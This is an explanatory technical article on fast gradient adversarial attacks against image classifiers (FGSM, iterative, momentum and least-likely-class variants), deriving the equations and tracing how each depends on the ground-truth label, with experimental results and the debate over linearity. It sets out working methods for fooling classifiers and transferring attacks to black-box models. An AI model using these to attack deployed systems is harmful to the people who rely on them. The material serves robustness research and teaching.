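# Fast gradient attacks on classifiers and their dependence on ground-truth labels

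## Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A fast gradient attack makes a machine-learning classifier fail by changing its input very slightly. The attacker calculates how changing each part of the input would affect the classifier's error, then moves the whole input one small step in the direction that raises the error most. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tried it on image classifiers.

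The error has to be a number, and computing it requires a correct answer to compare with the model's output. This answer, usually called the ground-truth label, comes from outside the model. It's easy to overlook how much the attack relies on this label, because the standard test sets include one for every image.

### From an input to a loss

A classifier is a function. It takes an input x (for an image, the list of pixel values) and returns one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and they don't sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit, which makes it positive, and dividing by the total:

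p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit for class k and p_k is the resulting probability. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

For a small case, borrow the setting of Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter: a grayscale image of two by two pixels, and three classes, cat, chicken and dog. Suppose the classifier returns logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities come out at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The prediction is "cat". Only the differences between logits matter, so 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities. (Programmers rely on this. The code in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) subtracts the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating, because the exponential of a large number can overflow the computer's arithmetic.)

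Now the label. Numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 would suggest that a chicken lies halfway between a cat and a dog, so the usual choice is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 everywhere else. A cat is (1, 0, 0) and a dog is (0, 0, 1). The cross-entropy loss compares this vector with the probabilities:

J = −Σ_k y_k ln p_k

Every term with y_k = 0 vanishes, leaving minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41, if the true class is cat, and −ln 0.090, or 2.41, if it is dog. The image and the model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the change of label alone makes the loss almost six times as large.

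The full notation is J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function.

### Two gradients from one loss

Training holds the inputs and labels fixed and adjusts the weights. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∇_θ J, which has one entry per weight giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that raising the true class's probability automatically lowers the others, because the softmax probabilities share a denominator.

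The attack holds the weights and the label fixed and changes the input. It computes the gradient ∇_x J, which has one entry per pixel, and moves the input in a direction that increases the loss. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a PyTorch tutorial, describes the attack as using the gradients that training relies on to change the data.

Backpropagation computes both. The algorithm first runs the input forward through the network to get the loss, and then applies the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, to find how the loss depends on each intermediate quantity. A single unit is enough to see why the second gradient costs so little extra. Say the unit computes a score s = w·x from one weight and one pixel, and the backward pass has already found that the loss changes at rate g as s changes. Then

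∂J/∂w = g·x and ∂J/∂x = g·w.

With w = 3, x = 0.5 and g = −0.2, the gradient for the weight is gx = −0.1 and the gradient for the pixel is gw = −0.6. Training would therefore raise the weight, and an attacker would darken the pixel. Both gradients use the same g, which the backward pass computes from the loss, so both depend on the label. Ordinary training stops at the first layer's weights because it doesn't update the images. Inkawhich's code needs one extra line, which sets a flag on the image so that PyTorch also keeps the gradient for the pixels.

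### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. The image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but it labels an altered copy "gibbon", even though the two photographs look identical to people.

Formal definitions of an adversarial example differ in whether they refer to the true label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reserves the term for a correctly classified image that the network misclassifies after a slight perturbation. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, instead ask for an x′ within distance ε of x whose predicted class differs from that of x. The two definitions agree when the model classifies x correctly. But if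 the model classifies a handwritten 3 as a 5, a perturbation that changes the prediction to 3 produces an adversarial example under the second definition, even though it corrects the mistake. Wiyatno and colleagues note this possibility when discussing one attack. Inkawhich's code avoids the problem by checking the label first and skipping every image that the model already misclassifies.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific class chosen by the attacker, called the target label.

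"Slightly" needs a measure too, and the usual measures are norms of the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual pixels:

- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length: square the changes, add them up, take the square root.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

These norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Images in MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.25, an L2 norm of 7 and an L1 norm of 196. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, all three norms equal 1. An L∞ limit of 0.25 therefore allows only the first change, while an L2 limit of 1 allows only the second.

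That limit is the budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the norm and the scale of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues motivate the L∞ version with an argument about precision. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when no pixel differs by more than that. Their panda example fits this argument because its ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of the image encoding after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers. Their MNIST experiments use an ε of 0.25, which is far above any rounding error. They justify this value instead on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits after a shift of that size.

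Inkawhich's tutorial runs the fast gradient attack on a small MNIST network at several budgets, and the results give a feel for the scale:

| L∞ budget ε | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% |
| 0.15 | 77.9% |
| 0.2 | 55.8% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% |
| 0.3 | 16.5% |

The network's accuracy falls unevenly as the budget grows. The first 0.05 lowers it by about two percentage points, while the step from 0.15 to 0.2 lowers it by 22. Inkawhich reports that the changes to the images start to become visible at 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.3, though a person can still name the digit.

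### Access to the model, and transfer

Computing ∇_x J requires the network's weights, which an attacker may not have. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. The fast gradient attack in its plain form is a white-box attack. Few real attackers have that much access, but NIST gives a reason to study white-box attacks anyway: they test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

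White-box attacks are also useful to black-box attackers because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, use its gradient to build an adversarial example, and submit that example to the real target.

Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST to measure how often different classifiers make the same mistakes on adversarial images. They built the images against a deep "maxout" network, kept the ones that fooled it, and showed them to a much simpler classifier, a single softmax layer. The softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, or 84.6% counting only images that both models got wrong. For an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, the second figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks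 trained by current methods all come to resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data, and so are vulnerable in the same directions. The softmax result fits this hypothesis well, but they concede that the hypothesis doesn't account for every mistake that carries over.

An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfer them to the target. Computing the gradient on the substitute still requires a value for y, so an attacker who does not know the true label must use something else in its place.

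### From slow search to a single step

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. NIST dates attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004, and credits two groups with independently finding an effective gradient-based method in 2013. Biggio and colleagues worked with linear classifiers, kernel methods and small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that deep image classifiers could also be fooled, and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

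Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as a search for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen class l. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the problem compactly: minimize the squared L2 distance between x and x′, subject to the classifier outputting l on x′ and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. The condition on the classifier's output makes this very hard to solve directly, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and minimized

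c·‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l)

with the pixel limits still in force. The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second pulls the network's output towards l. The constant c sets the balance. If c is too large, the image hardly moves and the network's answer stays the same; if it is too small, the image changes more than it needs to. So the method wraps one search inside another. An outer line search tries different values of c, and for each value a numerical optimizer called L-BFGS works through many steps, each of which takes fresh gradients from the network.

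On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people couldn't tell the altered images from the originals, and the same images often fooled networks with other architectures or training data. But the procedure was slow. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set so that a network would learn to resist them. This requires new examples for a very large number of images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes generating them with L-BFGS as almost impossible on big datasets.

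A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single gradient step. They argued that neural networks behave much more linearly than people had assumed. If so, the gradient at the original image gives an attacker nearly all the information needed to choose a direction, and one backward pass and one step of fixed size should be enough: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)). With ε at 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting MNIST images. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that L-BFGS searches for the smallest change that works, whereas the one-step method does not and relies on ε being small. For adversarial training, the saved computation is usually worth giving up the smallest change.

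The two methods also use different labels. The l in the 2013 formula can be any wrong class the attacker picks, while the y in the 2014 formula is the correct answer, which the attacker has to get from somewhere. MNIST and ImageNet come with labels, and Inkawhich's code reads each label from the test set along with the image. Goodfellow and colleagues define y as the targets that go with x, "for machine learning tasks that have targets". Many tasks don't have them. Most of the world's photographs are unlabelled, and when a program picks moves in a game, there is usually no record of the right move. The gradient can't be computed without a value for y, so the 2014 attack can't be run as written when no label is available.

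## How the fast gradient equations are derived

Once the attacker has a label to use as y, the problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. Solving this exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the fast gradient method replaces the true loss with a linear approximation, which makes the problem simple enough to solve by hand.

### The best step under each norm

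Write g for the gradient ∇_x J(θ, x, y) and η for the perturbation. If η is small,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·η

where g·η is the inner product g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + …, with one term per pixel. Nothing else on the right-hand side depends on η, so the attacker only has to make g·η as large as the budget allows. The label matters only through its effect on g.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, give the solution for three norms, linearizing the loss around x as above. (Goodfellow and colleagues write that they linearize around the current value of θ. This must be a slip, because the attack never changes θ.)

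An L∞ budget requires every η_i to lie between −ε and ε, so the attacker can choose the change to each pixel separately. The attacker adds ε where g_i is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative, which gives η = ε·sign(g). Each pixel contributes ε|g_i| to the predicted rise in the loss, for a total of ε‖g‖₁.

Under an L2 budget, changing one pixel more leaves less of the budget for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·η is at most ‖g‖₂‖η‖₂, with equality only when η points in the same direction as g. The attacker therefore rescales g to length ε, which gives η = ε·g/‖g‖₂ and a predicted rise of ε‖g‖₂.

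An L1 budget ε limits the total change across all pixels. A unit of change raises the loss most at the pixel whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude, so the whole budget should go there, for a predicted rise of ε‖g‖_∞. In practice, that pixel soon reaches 0 or 1. The attacker then applies the rest of the budget to the pixel with the next-largest entry, and so on until the budget runs out.

The table applies all three rules to an image of four pixels with g = (4, −2, 1, −2) and ε = 0.1.

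| Budget | Best perturbation | Predicted rise | Perturbation in the example | Rise in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖η‖_∞ ≤ ε | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.9 |
| ‖η‖₂ ≤ ε | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.08, −0.04, 0.02, −0.04) | 0.5 |
| ‖η‖₁ ≤ ε | all of ε on the largest entry of g | ε‖g‖_∞ | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

Doubling every entry of g would leave all three perturbations unchanged, so the overall size of the gradient has no effect on the attack. Under the sign rule, the relative sizes of the entries have no effect either. In the example, the third pixel moves as far as the first, although it affects the loss only a quarter as much.

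The L∞ attack has the largest predicted rise in the table only because a budget of ε = 0.1 is much looser in that norm than in the other two. Huang and colleagues make the comparison fairer by setting the L∞, L2 and L1 budgets to ε, ε√d and εd for an input with d entries, which are the norms of a perturbation that changes every entry by exactly ε. With d = 4, the predicted rises become 0.9, 1.0 and 1.6, and the order reverses. If one ignores the limits on pixel values, this order is the same for any gradient, because every perturbation within the L∞ budget is also within the matched L2 budget, and every perturbation within the L2 budget is also within the L1 budget.

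### Names, and keeping the input valid

Papers use the names of these attacks inconsistently. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "fast gradient method" (FGM) for the one-step attack under either the L∞ or the L2 norm, which leaves "fast gradient sign method" (FGSM) for the L∞ version, the only one that takes a sign. This is the clearest usage, but it isn't universal. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, reserve FGM for the L2 version, while Huang and colleagues call all three versions FGSM. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, print an equation for FGSM with no sign in it, x + ε·∇_x J. Taken literally, this equation describes a different attack, because the step size would depend on the size of the gradient and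 ε would no longer be a budget. Readers comparing two papers therefore have to check the formula as well as the name.

The sum x + η may not be a valid image. Subtracting 0.25 from a black pixel, for example, gives a negative number, which is outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Implementations therefore clip the result, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The cleverhans library, a collection of reference implementations of attacks, offers clipping as an option.

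Clipping keeps the perturbation within its budget, because it only moves pixels back towards their original values, but it makes the loss rise less than the formula predicts. Under the L∞ norm, the clipped perturbation is still the best available, since each pixel has its own limit and any unused part can't be transferred to another pixel. Under the L2 norm, the pixels share one budget and clipping leaves part of it unused, so an attacker could raise the loss slightly more by changing other pixels further.

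### When the model really is linear

The approximation is easiest to judge on a linear score w·x, with one weight per pixel, because there it is exact. The perturbation ε·sign(w) raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the average absolute weight times the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the score rises by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. Each pixel adds only 0.025 on average, but the total is large because none of the contributions cancel.

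Random changes of the same size change the score far less because their contributions mostly cancel. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random and all the weights have size 0.1, the average change in the score is zero and the typical change is 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7. Following the gradient's signs instead makes the change 28 times as large. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image.

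Goodfellow and colleagues showed experimentally that random noise has little in common with the attack. They trained maxout networks (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) on MNIST images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. Depending on the type of noise, the networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%, so training with noise hardly helped.

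Logistic regression, which chooses between two classes, adds a curve on top of the linear score, and FGSM is still exact. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The model gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where b is a constant, and the loss is

J = ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

The input affects this loss only through y(w·x + b), and the loss always rises as that quantity falls. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers it the most, η = −yε·sign(w), which lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The gradient of the loss is a positive number times −y·w, so FGSM produces exactly this perturbation. The argument holds for any ε, but the predicted rise in the loss, ε‖g‖₁, is still approximate. The true rise is larger because the loss is convex.

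Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM digits with ε = 0.25. FGSM is exact for this two-class model, but with three or more classes it is not exact even for a linear model, because raising the loss involves a trade-off among several wrong classes, and the best trade-off can change as the image changes.

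### The 2014 results

For deep networks nothing guaranteed that one step would work, so the original experiments were a real test. Goodfellow and colleagues began with MNIST and ε = 0.25. A shallow softmax classifier, which is a linear model for ten classes, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The deep maxout network, with its 89.4% error rate, was far more confident in its mistakes, at 97.6% on average. They also attacked a convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 0.1 that network got 87.15% of the images wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (Preprocessing had left the pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a change of 0.1 was a fifth of that.)

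Averaging several networks didn't help much. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the images built to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those built to fool just one member.

### Where one step falls short

The models of 2014 were small by later standards, and ImageNet was a harder test. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a large image classifier that mislabels about 22% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. FGSM raised its error rate to between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so the model still classified about a third of the photographs correctly.

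In one of their comparisons, raising ε from 2 to 16 reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network under FGSM only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Under the linear approximation, a step eight times as long would raise the loss eight times as much, so the approximation had clearly broken down by ε = 16. The gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and a long step goes beyond that region. Dong and colleagues found that the success rate on Inception v3 fell once the perturbation became large, and they attributed this to the same cause.

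The obvious remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x, x_{t+1} = Clip_ε( x_t + α·sign(∇_x J(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here α is the size of one step, and Clip_ε pulls every pixel back to within ε of its original value. This is the basic iterative method, also called iterative FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step and took 20 steps at ε = 16, so they computed 20 gradients per image instead of one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same attack but usually starts from a random point within the budget.

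They also tried aiming at a particular wrong class, the one that the network considers least likely for the original photograph. Writing y_LL for that class, the update becomes

x_{t+1} = Clip_ε( x_t − α·sign(∇_x J(θ, x_t, y_LL)) )

with a minus sign because the attacker now wants a low loss for the chosen class. This attack fooled the network on more than 99% of the images.

The extra steps may not explain the whole jump from under 70% to over 99%, because the least-likely-class attack also changes the label in the loss. The basic iterative method, which differs from FGSM only in taking more steps, reached 78% in a test where FGSM reached 65%. Dong and colleagues, however, got the plain iterative attack to 100% on Inception v3 with ten steps, against 72.3% for FGSM. The two groups used different step sizes and sets of images, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the gain comes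 from iteration alone.

### Transfer, and the momentum fix

The extra steps have a drawback besides the added computation. Kurakin and colleagues built adversarial images on one Inception v3 network at ε = 16 and tested them on three others: a second Inception v3 with a different random initialization, a version with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4.

| Attack | Error on the source network | Share of successful images that fooled the other three | Error of the other three on all images |
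|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 47–58% | 45–53% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 33–46% | 42–51% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 100% | 9–13% | 27–32% |

The middle column counts only the images that had fooled the source network. FGSM transferred best by that measure, at 47 to 58%, compared with 9 to 13% for the least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit by exploiting details of the source network that other networks don't share.

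The last column shows the result an attacker would get by submitting every image without first checking it on the source network. FGSM and the basic iterative method almost tie in that column because the iterative method starts with more successes but loses a larger share of them. The least-likely-class attack does badly on both measures. Its 27 to 32% is not far above the 22% of photographs that an Inception v3 misclassifies without any attack.

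Dong and colleagues set out to keep the strength of the iterative attack without losing transfer. Their method adds momentum, a running total of past gradients:

v_{t+1} = μ·v_t + ∇_x J(θ, x_t, y) / ‖∇_x J(θ, x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α·sign(v_{t+1})

The total v starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Setting μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative attack, while μ = 1, which produced the attacks that transferred best, weights every past gradient equally. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops an unusually large one from dominating the total. Setting α = ε/T for T steps keeps the total change within the budget without clipping. For an L2 budget, v/‖v‖₂ replaces sign(v).

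With ten steps at ε = 16, the momentum attack fooled the source network, again an Inception v3, on every image, and it fooled three other normally trained networks on 36 to 49% of them. On those three, FGSM succeeded on 25 to 28% of images and the plain iterative attack on 16 to 23%. FGSM didn't always beat plain iteration, though. Images built on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 35.8% of the time with the iterative attack and 32.7% with FGSM. Successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum, which Dong and colleagues think helps the attack avoid quirks of the source network. They also mention that the steadier steps might help by producing a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. A version that attacked several networks at once won both attack contests at a 2017 competition run by the machine-learning conference NIPS.

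### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their method as evidence that near-linearity causes adversarial examples. Researchers had previously guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity. In the new theory, small changes to the many inputs of a linear function can always add up to a large change in its output. Designers choose nearly linear units such as maxout because they are easy to train, so the property that makes networks easy to train would also make them vulnerable.

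Some of their other observations fit this theory. When they moved one image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, the changes in the network's ten logits were nearly piecewise linear, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. They also attacked an RBF network, which is strongly nonlinear. It misclassified 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

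Later proofs support part of the theory. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with random weights, where the sign of a single output decides the class. For an input with d entries and length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. One step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to flip the sign. If the input has 10,000 entries, its length is 100, so a step of length around 1 is only about 1% of that. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves a similar local linearity for deeper networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on the network's width and needed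 only approximate linearity along the gradient.

All these results concern untrained networks, though. Bubeck and colleagues point out that training can produce networks that are fairly robust to one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the theory's basic argument. They agreed that the change in a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but argued that the score itself grows too, so the ratio between the two stays the same. To check this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Making each classifier misclassify 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

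The right calculation depends on the weights. Enlarging an image turns each pixel into many similar pixels with similar weights, so w·x does grow in proportion to their number. If the weights have random signs, the terms of w·x mostly cancel. In the 784-pixel example, the score would then typically be no more than about 2.8, and an attack that shifts it by 19.6 would outweigh it. The random networks in the proofs are of this type. High dimension can therefore make a linear model fragile, depending on its weights.

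Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier's output depended only on the right half, which it weighted evenly. Following the gradient to the decision boundary turned the right half grey, and a person would also call that image borderline.

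Their own explanation is that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates this on 3s and 7s. It starts with a linear classifier and adds to the weights a multiple of a direction in which natural digits hardly vary. Accuracy on ordinary digits stays the same, but the larger the multiple, the smaller the perturbation needed to fool the classifier. These classifiers are all linear, so linearity can't explain why some are easier to fool than others.

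*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) raises two further objections. Some adversarial examples lie where the network isn't locally linear, and less linear classifiers haven't turned out to be more robust. The paper also disagrees with Tanay and Griffin, who blamed overfitting. In the paper's experiments, adversarial perturbations carried information about the target class that helped to classify new images.

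Recent work gives linearity a smaller role in explaining adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained linear networks with a narrow middle layer on artificial data. When that layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, the directions representing the classes had to overlap, which is called superposition. A small change to inputs unrelated to two classes could then change which of the two had the higher logit. The best L2 perturbation for raising one class's logit above another's follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, and the attacks that PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget.

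Both kinds of network were linear, but only one was vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that linearity lets the gradient find a weakness, while the overlap determines where the weaknesses are. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and their image classifiers suggest that other factors also matter. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well when the middle layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16).

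The 2014 theory explains well why a single, quickly computed step so often works, but it explains much less well why one classifier is fragile and another isn't. Gorton and Lewis (2025), who favour superposition as the main cause of adversarial examples, write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation is widely accepted.

### What the one-step attack is used for now

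Stronger attacks have long since replaced FGSM as a measure of worst-case robustness. *SDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating robustness, treats FGSM as the foundation for the basic iterative method, then PGD, and then APGD, which addresses the weaknesses of PGD's fixed step size. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) likewise introduces FGSM as a basis for adversarial testing, then uses PGD to generate the images for its experiments.

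FGSM is still used mainly because it takes little compute. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that it needs only one gradient calculation per example, which matters in adversarial training. The one-step L2 attack is also useful in small experiments. Gorton and Lewis added a little noise and then took a single L2 step to compare toy networks with different amounts of superposition. Those networks reconstruct their input, so the attack used the input in place of a label.

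FGSM also remains a standard first test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes it the main gradient-based check in an auditing task for AI agents, but acknowledges that PGD is substantially stronger, so FGSM is a relatively easy check to pass. *Perturbing the Phase* (2026) tests more thoroughly, running FGSM alongside random-start, iterative and momentum versions to compare networks that compute with complex numbers against ordinary ones.

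Outside image recognition, the attacker often can't change every input feature. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) applies FGSM to network traffic records and alters only the features an attacker could change. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (2026) describes a malicious insider who copies a trained model from a company's machine-learning platform, runs FGSM over a clean dataset, and uploads the altered data to damage the model in use. The insider already has y because the clean dataset includes the ground-truth labels.

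Some papers omit the label from the formula. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), which develops a successor to the momentum attack, writes the loss as J(x). The shorter notation is harmless when the label is fixed and known, but computing the gradient of a cross-entropy loss still requires a label.

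## What the label does in the loss

The cross-entropy loss is simple enough to differentiate by hand, and doing so shows which part of the gradient comes from the label and which from the model.

### The gradient, class by class

Because p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), the logarithm of p_k is z_k − ln Σ_j exp(z_j). The entries of y sum to 1, so the loss becomes

J = −Σ_k y_k z_k + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

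As z_k rises, the first term changes at rate −y_k. The second changes at rate exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k again. Therefore

∂J/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

Every logit depends on the input, and the chain rule adds up their effects:

∇_x J = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇_x z_k

Here ∇_x z_k is the input direction that raises logit k fastest. With a one-hot label, its coefficient is negative (p_k − 1) for the labelled class and positive (p_k) for every other class. A step along the gradient therefore pushes the labelled class's logit down and the others up, most strongly for the classes to which the model already assigns high probability.

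Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, print the same gradient with the labelled class written separately. Another arrangement isolates the label completely:

∇_x J = Σ_k p_k ∇_x z_k − ∇_x z_y

In the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the probability-weighted sum of the logit gradients is the same for every label. The label only determines which class's logit gradient, ∇_x z, is subtracted from that sum. Switching the label from class a to class b therefore changes the loss gradient by ∇_x z_a − ∇_x z_b, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the classes.

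### Three labels for one input

Take a classifier with two inputs, three classes and logits z = (x₁, x₂, −x₁ − x₂). At x = (1, 0.5) the logits are 1, 0.5 and −1.5, which give probabilities of 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049, so the model predicts class 1. The gradients of the three logits are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1).

If the label is class 1, the gradient of the loss is

−0.4078·(1, 0) + 0.3592·(0, 1) + 0.0486·(−1, −1) = (−0.4564, 0.3106)

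FGSM with ε = 0.3 lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which moves the input to (0.7, 0.8). The logits become 0.7, 0.8 and −1.5, and the model predicts class 2. The loss rises from 0.52 to 0.80, slightly above the linear approximation of 0.75.

The table repeats the calculation for the other two labels, starting from the same input each time.

| Label | Gradient | New input | New probabilities | New prediction |
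|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (−0.456, 0.311) | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.451, 0.499, 0.050 | Class 2 |
| Class 2 | (0.544, −0.689) | (1.3, 0.2) | 0.718, 0.239, 0.044 | Class 1 |
| Class 3 | (1.544, 1.311) | (1.3, 0.8) | 0.610, 0.370, 0.020 | Class 1 |

With class 2 as the label, both signs reverse and the step makes the model more confident in class 1. Each of the three steps lowers the probability of its own label, as the formula implies, but only the first changes the prediction, because its label, class 1, is the class the model was predicting.

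Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, saw the same pattern in an experiment with two inputs and three classes. They picked a point whose correct label was class 0 and ran PGD from it once with each label. The attack moved toward the decision boundary with the correct label and into the interior of class 0 with either wrong label.

They then tried wrong labels at a larger scale, in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For between 5% and 50% of the training images, they gave the attack a randomly flipped label but still trained the network on the correct one. The more labels they flipped, the better the network did on ordinary images and the worse on attacked ones. Their explanation is that an image perturbed with the wrong label is no longer adversarial, so the network was in effect training on a mixture of attacked and ordinary images.

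### With two classes, only the sign changes

When there are only two classes, p₂ − y₂ is always the negative of p₁ − y₁, and the gradient simplifies to

∇_x J = (p₁ − y₁)(∇_x z₁ − ∇_x z₂)

For any two-class network, the label affects only the leading coefficient of the gradient, which is negative if the label is class 1 and positive if it is class 2. For a linear model, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) derives the gradient as (p − ỹ)w, where p is the probability of class 1 and ỹ is 1 if the label is class 1 and 0 otherwise.

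If p = 0.98, the gradient is −0.02w with one label and 0.98w with the other. The second is 49 times as long, but FGSM ignores the gradient's length, so the two steps are the same size and point in opposite directions. An attacker with the wrong label would therefore change the input in the way that helps the model most. An attacker who chose the label by tossing a coin would get the right step half the time.

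### Confident predictions and vanishing gradients

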